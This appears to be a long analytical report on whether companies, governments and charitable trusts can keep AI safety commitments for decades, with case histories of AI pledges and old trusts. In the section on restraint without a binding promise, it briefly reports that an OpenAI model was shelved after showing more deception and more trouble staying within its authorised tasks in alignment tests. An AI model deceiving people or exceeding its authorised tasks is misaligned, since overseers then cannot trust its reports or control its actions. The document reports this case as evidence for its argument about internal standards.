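# Which institutions could hold AI safety commitments for many decades

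## What it takes to hold an AI safety commitment for decades

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a company, government or other body about how it will build, use or restrain artificial intelligence. Many need to last only a few months, until a test is finished or a model is on sale. Others are worth little unless institutions keep them for decades, through many changes of leadership and after the people who made them have died. Which institutions could do this is partly a question about AI but mostly one about institutions, which have a long record to consult.

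Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) makes this promise "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Governments might agree to halt a dangerous line of research, but a halt that lapsed after five years might only postpone the danger. A company might promise to share its profits with the public if AI one day makes it enormously rich. Or its founders might write a public purpose into its charter, which matters most when that purpose conflicts with profit.

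A company's decision to hold itself back for now differs from all of these. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may well be a good decision, but later leaders can usually undo such decisions.

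### Why a sincere promise may not be credible

A commitment here means a promise about future conduct, made so that breaking it later is difficult or damaging for the promiser. It is credible if others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it even when doing so is against their interests. Someone who promises sincerely may still break the promise because of what economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best when made is no longer best for the decision maker when the time comes to act.

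Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that shows some dangerous ability. At first the promise requires no sacrifice, and it wins the trust of staff and regulators. Six years later the ability appears. By then the company has spent billions, a rival is a few weeks behind, and the company's leaders honestly believe they would handle the technology more carefully than the rival would. Continuing to train the model now looks reasonable to them, perhaps even responsible, although the promise was sincere. Outsiders who can foresee this will discount the promise from the first day, which shrinks even its early benefits.

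Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that when many AI agents deal with each other and with people, and nobody can make credible commitments, the parties may miss bargains that would have left all of them better off. They also list rigid and mistaken commitments as a danger, and limits on the power to commit as one possible remedy. Institutions face the same danger. A company that promised to preserve a retired model might discover that the model is so dangerous that keeping any copy invites theft, which would make the promise a bad one to keep. Somebody therefore has to be able to judge when a promise no longer serves its purpose, but that discretion is also the easiest way out for a promiser who merely finds the promise expensive.

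### What a steward has to do

A steward is a body that keeps, interprets or enforces a commitment, whether its own or another's. The three jobs require different abilities, so a body that is good at one may be very bad at the others.

Keeping is the custodian's job. For model weights, this means storage that does not decay, copies in more than one place, the decryption keys, and enough documentation for an engineer in 2070 to get the model running. Interpreting means deciding what the promise requires in circumstances its authors did not foresee, such as whether a company has kept its word if the old hardware is gone and no machine can read the tape that holds the weights. Enforcing means making a party comply when it wants out. An archive might look after records for three centuries without having any power to enforce a commitment. A court can compel compliance, but normally only once somebody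 with the right to sue brings a case, and it will not store the weights itself.

An institution can also survive without keeping its commitments. Florian Ulrich Jehn, in a forum post on long-lived organisations, asks whether the Catholic Church is still the same organisation it was 2,000 years ago. For a commitment, the more useful question is whether the institution still does the particular thing it promised. A church or company can last for centuries while dropping one obligation after another, and dropping them may be part of how it lasts. A promise can also outlive the institution that made it, as when Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations.

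### Death, drift and capture

The simplest way for a steward to fail is to stop existing, and there are good data on how long companies last. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) tracked more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009, counting a company as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped reporting them. The typical half-life was about ten years, though estimates ranged from seven to twelve depending on the method, and the risk of death was roughly the same at every age.

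"Death" here includes mergers and acquisitions, which accounted for 45% of the exits, while bankruptcy accounted for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. This is only mildly comforting for someone relying on a company's promise, because after a takeover the offices and staff may carry on much as before while the decision about an old pledge passes to people who never made it. It is therefore rather uncertain how long a promise tied to a company's lifetime will last.

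Mission drift is gradual change in what an institution pursues while its name and legal form stay the same. The classic account is by the sociologist Robert Michels, who studied political parties before the First World War. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, he argues that a class needs organisation to pursue its common aims, but that organisation requires officials, who come to dominate the members who elected them. He summarised this as "Who says organization says oligarchy", a line quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*. Later writers applied the theory to trade unions that had become ends in themselves. According to a companion entry, *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, critics doubt that the tendency is universal or inevitable enough to count as a law, so it seems safer to treat it as a constant pressure. The staff of an AI safety body will have salaries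 and reputations that depend on the body's survival, and some of them will find reasons to be lenient if a lenient report secures next year's budget.

Philip Selznick described another route in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency the US government created in 1933 to dam a river and develop a poor region. The agency's managers won local acceptance by giving established farming interests a say in its agricultural work. But those interests also brought their preferences into the agency, which compromised on some of its own conservation aims. Selznick called this process co-optation. An AI inspectorate that depends on the companies for access to models and for experienced recruits would be vulnerable to much the same process.

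An institution is captured when the interests it was meant to restrain control its decisions. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought industries often want the state to protect them from new rivals rather than give them cash, since newcomers would soon share in a cash subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Readers have associated the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, though the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The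 Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. An industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule is good for everybody. They argue that showing capture requires a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish weak capture from strong. If a regulation brings benefits B at cost K, and capture wastes an amount C, then capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above zero, or above whatever threshold makes regulation worth having. Only strong capture, which pushes the total below that threshold, justifies scrapping or replacing the regulator.

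Moss and Carpenter, in the same book's *Conclusion*, suspect that strong capture is rare. In one supposedly classic case, later writers blamed incumbent broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927. There turned out to be essentially no historical evidence for this, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter credit existing defences such as judicial review, the press and compulsory public comment on draft rules, and add others such as independent experts and official devil's advocates within agencies. They take more seriously "cultural" capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe they are serving the public.

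This is a good reply to fatalism about regulators, but it applies only partly to long AI commitments. A partly captured clean-air agency still makes the air somewhat cleaner, but a steward who gives way once on deleting weights, or on restarting a forbidden line of research, may lose everything the promise protected. Whether anyone intended the loss matters little to the beneficiaries. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a rule against lobbying won't stop unintended drift.

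### The arithmetic of lasting

The hazard rate is the chance that something still in existence ends in a given year. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t. A rate of 2% a year gives a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, and a rate of 0.5% gives a 78% chance.

Suppose an institution has a 0.5% chance of ending each year and, while it exists, a 2% chance each year of dropping a commitment. Over 50 years, the institution has about a 78% chance of surviving and, if it survives, about a 36% chance of having kept the commitment throughout. The chance that the commitment lasts 50 years is therefore about 28% (0.78 × 0.36).

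| | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, 0.5% a year | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Promise, 2% a year | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| Promise held by that body | 78% | 28% | 8% |
| Listed company with a ten-year half-life | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The percentages in the first three rows are illustrative, but they show that reducing the promise's hazard helps more than reducing the body's. Halving the body's hazard raises the 50-year figure from 28% to 32%, while halving the promise's hazard raises it to 47%. Choosing a steward for its great age therefore addresses the smaller of the two problems. A 90% chance of lasting 50 years requires a combined hazard of only about 0.2% a year.

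Assuming constant, independent hazards leaves out a good deal. Risk may change with age, though theorists disagree about whether it rises or falls. Daepp and colleagues review arguments that new firms are fragile because they lack skills and relationships, that starting capital protects them at first, and that old firms become rigid or obsolete. A constant rate fits their own data fairly well, but not for the oldest companies. They extrapolate from a hazard of about 10% a year and calculate that none of 100 million companies should reach the age of 200, but some companies in Japan and Europe have.

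Part of the explanation may be that some bodies have higher hazards than others. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that if each thing has a constant hazard that we do not know, the hazard we should assign to it falls as it ages, because things with high hazards drop out early. Suppose half of a group of bodies have an annual hazard of 0.5% and the other half 3.5%. The average hazard in the first year is 2%. After 50 years 47% survive, compared with 36% if every body had a 2% hazard. About four fifths of the survivors come from the lower-hazard half, so the average hazard among them is about 1%, although no body's own hazard has changed. A body's old age is therefore some evidence that its hazard is low, but not that ageing lowered it. Ord finds that the effect can persist even when everything in the group is slowly weakening, provided the hazards grow more slowly than exponentially.

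Independence is the shakier assumption, I would say, were this a matter of taste; in fact time inconsistency contradicts it directly.

 

The risk that a promise will fail changes over time. A promise to halt research may face no pressure for 30 years and then an even chance of failure in a single month, when the research becomes possible and profitable. An institution and its promise can also fail together, as when a bankrupt company's creditors sell whatever it was guarding, or the institution may survive because its leaders broke the promise. Giving the same task to several institutions helps only to the extent that their risks are independent. Two archives with independent hazards of 2% a year give about a 60% chance that at least one copy lasts 50 years, but if both are under the same government, a single decree may close them.

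### The trouble with famous survivors

One way to build a lasting institution might be to copy the oldest ones. In a study that Jehn discusses, Frederic Hanusch and Frank Biermann identified 12 patterns shared by 12 organisations, each among the oldest in its field, including the Imperial House of Japan, the Swedish central bank and the Freemasons. The patterns include support from elites, ties to the state and something like a monopoly. Jehn finds them reasonable but warns that another set of old organisations might yield different ones, and notes that the list omits forcibly suppressing rivals, a method with a long history.

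The deeper problem is that there is no comparison group. Many banks and religious houses that disappeared also had rich patrons and political connections. Some institutions will last by chance alone. If 1,000 identical bodies each had a 2% chance of failing every year, about 18 would still exist after 200 years, and historians could find something to admire in each of them. Surviving so far also guarantees little about the future. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese builder founded in 578 and one of the 12, went into liquidation in 2006. It is more informative to compare a survivor with similar bodies that failed, and to track whether a particular promise was kept rather than whether a name survived.

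### Four questions for any steward

Whatever the institution, and whether it lived or died, the same four questions bring out how well it could hold a promise.

How long a commitment lasts depends partly on who can end it. If one board can end it with a single vote, it will last only as long as that board supports it. Entrenchment, meaning rules that make a provision harder to change than ordinary ones, increases the number of people who must agree to end it.

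Breaches of an AI safety commitment may be hard to detect. A pensioner notices a missed payment within days, but if someone deleted a file in a private data centre or quietly restarted a halted project, people outside the building might not notice for years.

To last for decades, an AI safety commitment needs a party that can block actions it objects to. A right to sue, a veto or control of the money can give a party that power, whereas a newspaper columnist can only complain. The party also needs legitimacy, meaning that those affected accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision. Without legitimacy, it may win one confrontation and lose its powers in the next.

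An AI safety commitment is more likely to last if someone alive has a salary, a reputation or a legal claim that depends on it. Stigler argued that small, organised groups with much at stake tend to beat a large public in which each person has little at stake. This puts long AI commitments at a disadvantage, because many of their beneficiaries are not yet born, while the people who would profit from breaking them are alive, well funded and present when decisions are made.

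## How AI safety pledges have fared since 2023

AI companies have made most of their formal safety pledges since 2023. That is too recent to show which could last for decades, but several have already come under pressure and some no longer exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism actually in operation for the most capable AI systems. Any outside steward would have to improve on the record of these commitments.

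### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises, in September 2023. If a model had a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would put matching safeguards in place before going further, and it would pause if it could not get them ready in time. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, and described the second and third in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

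The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think many people still took the pledge to be binding.

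The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the more demanding safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

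Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, in an appendix. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all those at the frontier can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. The second promise does not apply if even one frontier competitor cannot show this, and Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

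Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement on the same day. It said the thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had already arrived. Governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

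Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This seems right, but it is as much a reason to let someone else judge whether a model has crossed a threshold as it is to drop the promise.

In the standard account of time inconsistency, a promiser breaks its word once keeping it becomes hard. Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point, writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing it early is more honest than waiting and gives outsiders time to react, but they lose the protection either way.

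### The critics' reply

Much of the argument took place in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another complained that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. A defender replied that the purpose had always been to build support for regulation, that earlier writing on if-then commitments had openly discussed escape clauses, and that a completely new kind of policy was certain to change a lot. He also asked who had promised what, saying he had seen few specifics.

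The sharpest objection came from a critic who wrote that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time: "That's not how commitments work." Under the 2026 text, Anthropic's chief executive and one designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May 2026 and a fourth in July. Most of these revisions may be harmless or even improvements, but when one board can rewrite a promise, only the risk to the company's reputation deters it from weakening that promise.

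Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they think the last option was best. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the company's candour, but it implies that the original commitment was never very credible. They also accept that dropping the pledge had a downside, because a pause would have signalled danger in a way that even a frank published report will not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a spiral in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments further.

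Anthropic's February revision of its safety pledges damaged its reputation in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included both people who want AI built as fast as possible and safety researchers who want it slowed down. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the revision and published its reasons, but it is hard to dispute that the pledges were weakened.

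Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest such sale ever. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for had the company kept its pledge, but it could evidently bear any penalty investors imposed.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

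*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

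The weakest item was the security of model weights, on which no company except possibly Palantir got full marks. The paper reports the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The two differ because the abstract's figure is calculated with a score of zero for Palantir, while the detailed table lists the full three points. Only the higher figure fits the overall mean.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well might score too low because it has good reason to say little about how. Scores can also be too high. Watermarking of AI-generated audio and images scored 92%, largely because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. Some commitments were worded so loosely that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point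 for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing private information with the government, and no company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. Wang and colleagues blame the shortfalls on vague wording and the lack of any way to check compliance, and they recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment. Their study cannot show how much the companies would have done without signing.

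### Google and OpenAI

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

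In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had specified the total but published no yearly schedule, so an outsider could not have shown in the first year that the company was behind.

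### Governments changed course too

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments when the order was revoked. Those commitments had no enforcement, so the new government had little to repeal.

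The two public bodies that test advanced models kept doing so after their governments changed their names and missions in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave bias and free speech aside. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with a brief that gave more weight to American competitiveness. Both governments announced the changes openly, unlike in ordinary mission drift, but companies and citizens who had relied on the original missions had no vote on the new ones.

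### Restraint without a binding promise

Companies do sometimes hold back models on safety grounds. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is probably the best evidence that an internal standard can stop a commercially valuable product. OpenAI lost little by shelving the model, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

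Anthropic, too, paused the general release of new advanced models that month, nine months after giving up its broader pledge to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That may be sincere, but whether the company stops would depend on what its leaders believe at the time, and its leaders will change.

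Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies may be a more durable development. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators could notice a breach that people outside the company would not see. They cannot stop one, however, and their presence depends on the companies' invitation. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would end that dependence.

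### A promise that ends with the company

Of the AI safety pledges made since 2023, Anthropic's 2025 promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models is the most clearly intended to last. Storing weights costs little compared with training, keeping them gives competitors no advantage, and there is no sign so far that Anthropic has broken the promise.

Anthropic guarantees that it will keep the weights only for as long as the company exists. If it were liquidated, the guarantee would end when the weights were most at risk. They would be among the company's most valuable property, so creditors would want them sold, and a buyer would not normally owe anything to people who had only read the announcement. The buyer might preserve the weights, lock them away or delete them. A takeover, which is a more likely end for a listed company, would be less clear, because Anthropic might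 still exist as a subsidiary while its new owner decided what to store.

The software industry has a partial remedy in escrow, where a third party holds a copy of a program's code and gives it to customers if the supplier fails. A similar arrangement could work for model weights. An outside archive would hold an encrypted copy, another body would hold the keys, and written instructions would take effect if Anthropic closed or changed owners. Each extra copy could be stolen, so the arrangement would need better security than most archives now have. It would also need funding that did not depend on whatever money the company had left at the end.

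### Cost, vagueness or rivals

| Pledge | What happened | Cost of keeping it | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Removed in 2025 | Lost defence work | Fairly clear |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing for alignment (2023) | Reportedly never delivered | High | A number but no schedule |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready (2023) | Dropped in 2026 | Very high if rivals continued | Clear rule, blurry thresholds |
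| Anthropic: safeguards against help with biological weapons | In force since May 2025 | Moderate | Detailed |
| White House commitments (2023) | About half met, on public evidence | Mostly low | Often vague |
| Anthropic: preserve weights (2025) | No known breach | Low so far | Clear, but tied to the company's life |

Cost best explains this record. The companies abandoned, or reportedly failed to deliver, the promises that threatened large amounts of revenue or computing power, and have mostly kept the less expensive ones. The evidence is limited, because there are only six pledges and outsiders can only guess what each would have cost. Vagueness explains the record poorly, because Google's ban and OpenAI's 20% pledge were among the clearest promises anyone made. But vague wording does make failure hard to prove, which may be why nobody withdrew the White House commitments.

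Low cost also doesn't ensure that companies keep a pledge. None of the 16 companies met the indicator for explaining AI to the public, though doing so would not have strained their budgets. They probably failed to meet it because nobody was asking them to.

Rivals matter mainly because they affect how much a company loses by keeping a safety pledge. A pause would set Anthropic back far less if its competitors paused too, and Google could turn down defence work more easily if other companies did the same. OpenAI's computing pledge fits this pattern less well, since the alignment team was competing for computing power with other parts of its own company. When the loss depends on rivals, a steward with power over one company can make it keep its promise but cannot make the promise easier to keep. Pledges to pause therefore need a body that can bind several companies at once, while a single archive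 could look after a company's old weights with only that company's cooperation.

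## Charitable trusts and endowed foundations

An archive that kept a failed AI company's model weights would need its own money and a legal duty that outlasted its founders. In English-speaking countries, the usual way to provide both is a charitable trust. A donor gives property to trustees under a deed or will that states the trust's purpose. The trustees legally own the property but owe a fiduciary duty to follow the donor's terms, manage the property prudently and put the trust's purpose ahead of their own interests. Their successors take on the same duty, whether or not they agree with the purpose.

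Charitable trusts can last forever, and few other private arrangements can last as long. The common law long refused to enforce certain dispositions of property beyond the lives of people already living plus 21 years, and Dale (2017) notes that many American states now allow 90 years. Charitable trusts are exempt from such limits.

In a private trust, named beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaks the terms. A charitable trust benefits the public, or a part of it whose membership changes, so the law leaves most enforcement to a public authority. In the United States this is usually the state's attorney general, and in England and Wales a regulator, the Charity Commission, handles much of the enforcement. Members of the public seldom have standing, the right to bring a case.

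Terms that last for ever will sometimes stop making sense. The legal remedy is cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that 31 states had adopted by 2015, a court may redirect a gift if its purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful", but the new use must be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes (Tait 2015, *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*). Judges more readily grant deviation, a milder doctrine that lets a court change how trustees run a trust if something happens that the donor did not anticipate. One law professor whom Tait cites complains that a court can decide a case in advance by choosing whether to call it cy-près or deviation.

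### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in a codicil to his will, signed in 1789, the year before he died. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, after which he expected it to reach about £4 million.

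The loan program failed while the fund still had money. Boston lent nearly the whole fund at first, but by 1836 less than 6% was out on loan, and the city made its last loan in about 1886. Apprenticeships had declined, and applicants struggled to find people who would guarantee their debts. The managers had meanwhile invested most of the fund with an insurance company. At the end of the first century they paid out about $329,000, which, with interest and an equal gift from Andrew Carnegie, built and equipped a technical school.

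In 1958 the state legislature and the city agreed to end Boston's trust 33 years early and give the money to the school, if the courts allowed it. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts refused in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). The fund's managers had argued that the trust's only purpose was to make loans, and that this was now impossible. The judges thought that Franklin had also meant to make gifts to the city and the state on fixed dates, and that this was still achievable. In 1977 legislators tried to promise the money to Boston University, but the judges advised that their bill was unconstitutional. The trust expired on 30 June 1991 with $4.65 million, and in a second *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) the court ordered the city and state to distribute it under Franklin's own terms.

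Boston's fund grew by about 4.5% a year in its first century and 4% in its second. These rates were only slightly lower than Franklin had assumed, but they left the fund with roughly a quarter of the $18 million (at the 1791 exchange rate) he had projected. Philadelphia's fund did worse on identical terms, so the terms alone can't explain Boston's better result. It held $172,350 by 1907 and about $2 million in 1990, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. The city first planned to spend its $520,000 share on promoting tourism, until a public outcry led a panel to recommend training young people in trades. In both cities, the money and the date Franklin set for it lasted, but the activity he cared about depended on a kind of apprenticeship that disappeared.

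### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the needy in Marin and for other charitable purposes there. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States. The tax authorities valued her shares in a small oil company at about $11.7 million, but when Shell bought the company four years later, the shares turned out to be worth $253 million.

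The San Francisco Foundation, which served Marin and four other counties, knew how much money there was when it agreed to distribute it. Like most community foundations, it had a variance power, a clause in its rules that let it change the purpose of a gift without going to court. Using the power required a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984, four members voted to change the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy-près instead.

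The foundation argued that spending everything in Marin was inefficient when its neighbours were poorer, though it did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes how the foundation tried to show this inefficiency by calling its own staff to testify about the shortcomings of grants they had made in Marin. Its lawyers later insisted that the witnesses had been careful not to disparage the grants, but the recipients were furious. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation gave up its petition and resigned as trustee. The trust paid more than $12 million to lawyers for the various sides.

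Some supporters of the change carried on without the foundation, so the judge still had to rule. On 15 August 1986 he held that "neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy constitutes impracticability", and he found that Buck would have wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever it was worth. Nobody appealed, so the case is a weak precedent, but it led critics of the result to campaign for courts to be able to consider waste. The Uniform Trust Code added the word "wasteful" in 2000. A similar document, the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, warns that a merely better use for the money is not enough to justify a change. Still, lawmakers can evidently loosen the terms of a trust long after the donor has died.

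### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on paintings, including 181 Renoirs. In 1922 he chartered a foundation to house them in Merion, just outside Philadelphia. He forbade the foundation to sell or lend any painting and required that, after he and his wife died, every one stay exactly where it hung. By 1998 the foundation had spent the last of its endowment, partly on legal fights with the local authorities. In 2002 it asked a court for permission to move the gallery to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations had offered to help raise $150 million, but only if the gallery moved.

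Judge Stanley Ott approved the move on 13 December 2004. He saw "no viable alternative", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005), and he found signs that Barnes had expected more people to see the collection after his death. The Art Law Report (2011) describes the ruling as cy-près, but Tait explains that the formal ground was deviation. Ott treated art education as the purpose and the building in Merion as an administrative detail. Barnes might have considered the building part of the purpose, since he had specified where each picture was to hang.

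The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reports that the Barnes Foundation had spent at least $1.5 million on its case for moving the gallery, while its only opponents in court, three art students, had spent about $30,000. The students took part as "friends of the court", so it was unclear whether they could appeal. The state's attorney general had gone to court in 1960 to make the foundation admit the public, as its terms required, but this time the office supported changing the terms. Judge Ott later dismissed further challengers for lack of standing. The new gallery opened in 2012 with the rooms re-created and the paintings in their old arrangements.

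In the Buck case, the county, the attorney general and Beryl Buck's own lawyer, who was a co-trustee, had all fought the change. No comparable party defended Barnes's terms. That may have decided the two cases, but so may their finances, since the Barnes foundation's near-bankruptcy was a much better reason to change a trust than the Buck trust's windfall. Julian Bond, then chairman of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, worried that after the Barnes ruling "someone with more money and better lawyers" could change any donor's gift. The foundation's chairman replied that the board had decided to move before it approached the new donors. Even if he was right, a steward that runs out of money has to ask for more, and whoever provides it can set conditions.

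### Who watches the trustees

Trustees can also run a trust for their own benefit while leaving its written terms unchanged. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop left her estate to educate Hawaiian children, and in her will she asked the justices of the Kingdom of Hawaii's Supreme Court to choose the five trustees. The justices continued to choose them after Hawaii became a republic, then an American territory and then a state.

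By the 1990s the Bishop Estate was the largest private landowner in Hawaii. ICNL's *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* reports that it had never spent more than about $70 million a year on charitable work, or under 1% of its estimated value. The will required the trustees to spend the estate's income each year, and about ten children applied for each school place. *Broken Trust*, a newspaper essay by King, Kekumano and colleagues (1997), attacked the trustees' pay and the "web of relationships" between the estate and the judiciary. Some trustees had also invested their own money in the same deals as the estate.

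The attorney general investigated, but the probate court let the trustees withhold documents from the state. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, would not negotiate over the estate's tax exemption unless all five trustees left, according to the court order printed in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999). A judge then removed four of them, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reports that he criticised their "inaction and indifference". In December 1999 the estate agreed to pay more than $9 million and accept five years of close federal oversight. The IRS succeeded because it could revoke an exemption worth tens of millions of dollars a year. But its legal interest was in the exemption, so it might not have investigated a trust that cheated its beneficiaries without breaking tax rules.

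Attorneys general also have political interests, which can affect how they supervise trusts. In 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company, so that its wealth would not depend on one business. Local people were outraged. The attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick, whose study Tait cites, estimate that blocking the sale cost the company's shareholders about $2.7 billion. An attorney general in a state where an AI company employed thousands of voters could face similar pressure, probably to favour the company.

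### Terms too rigid to adapt

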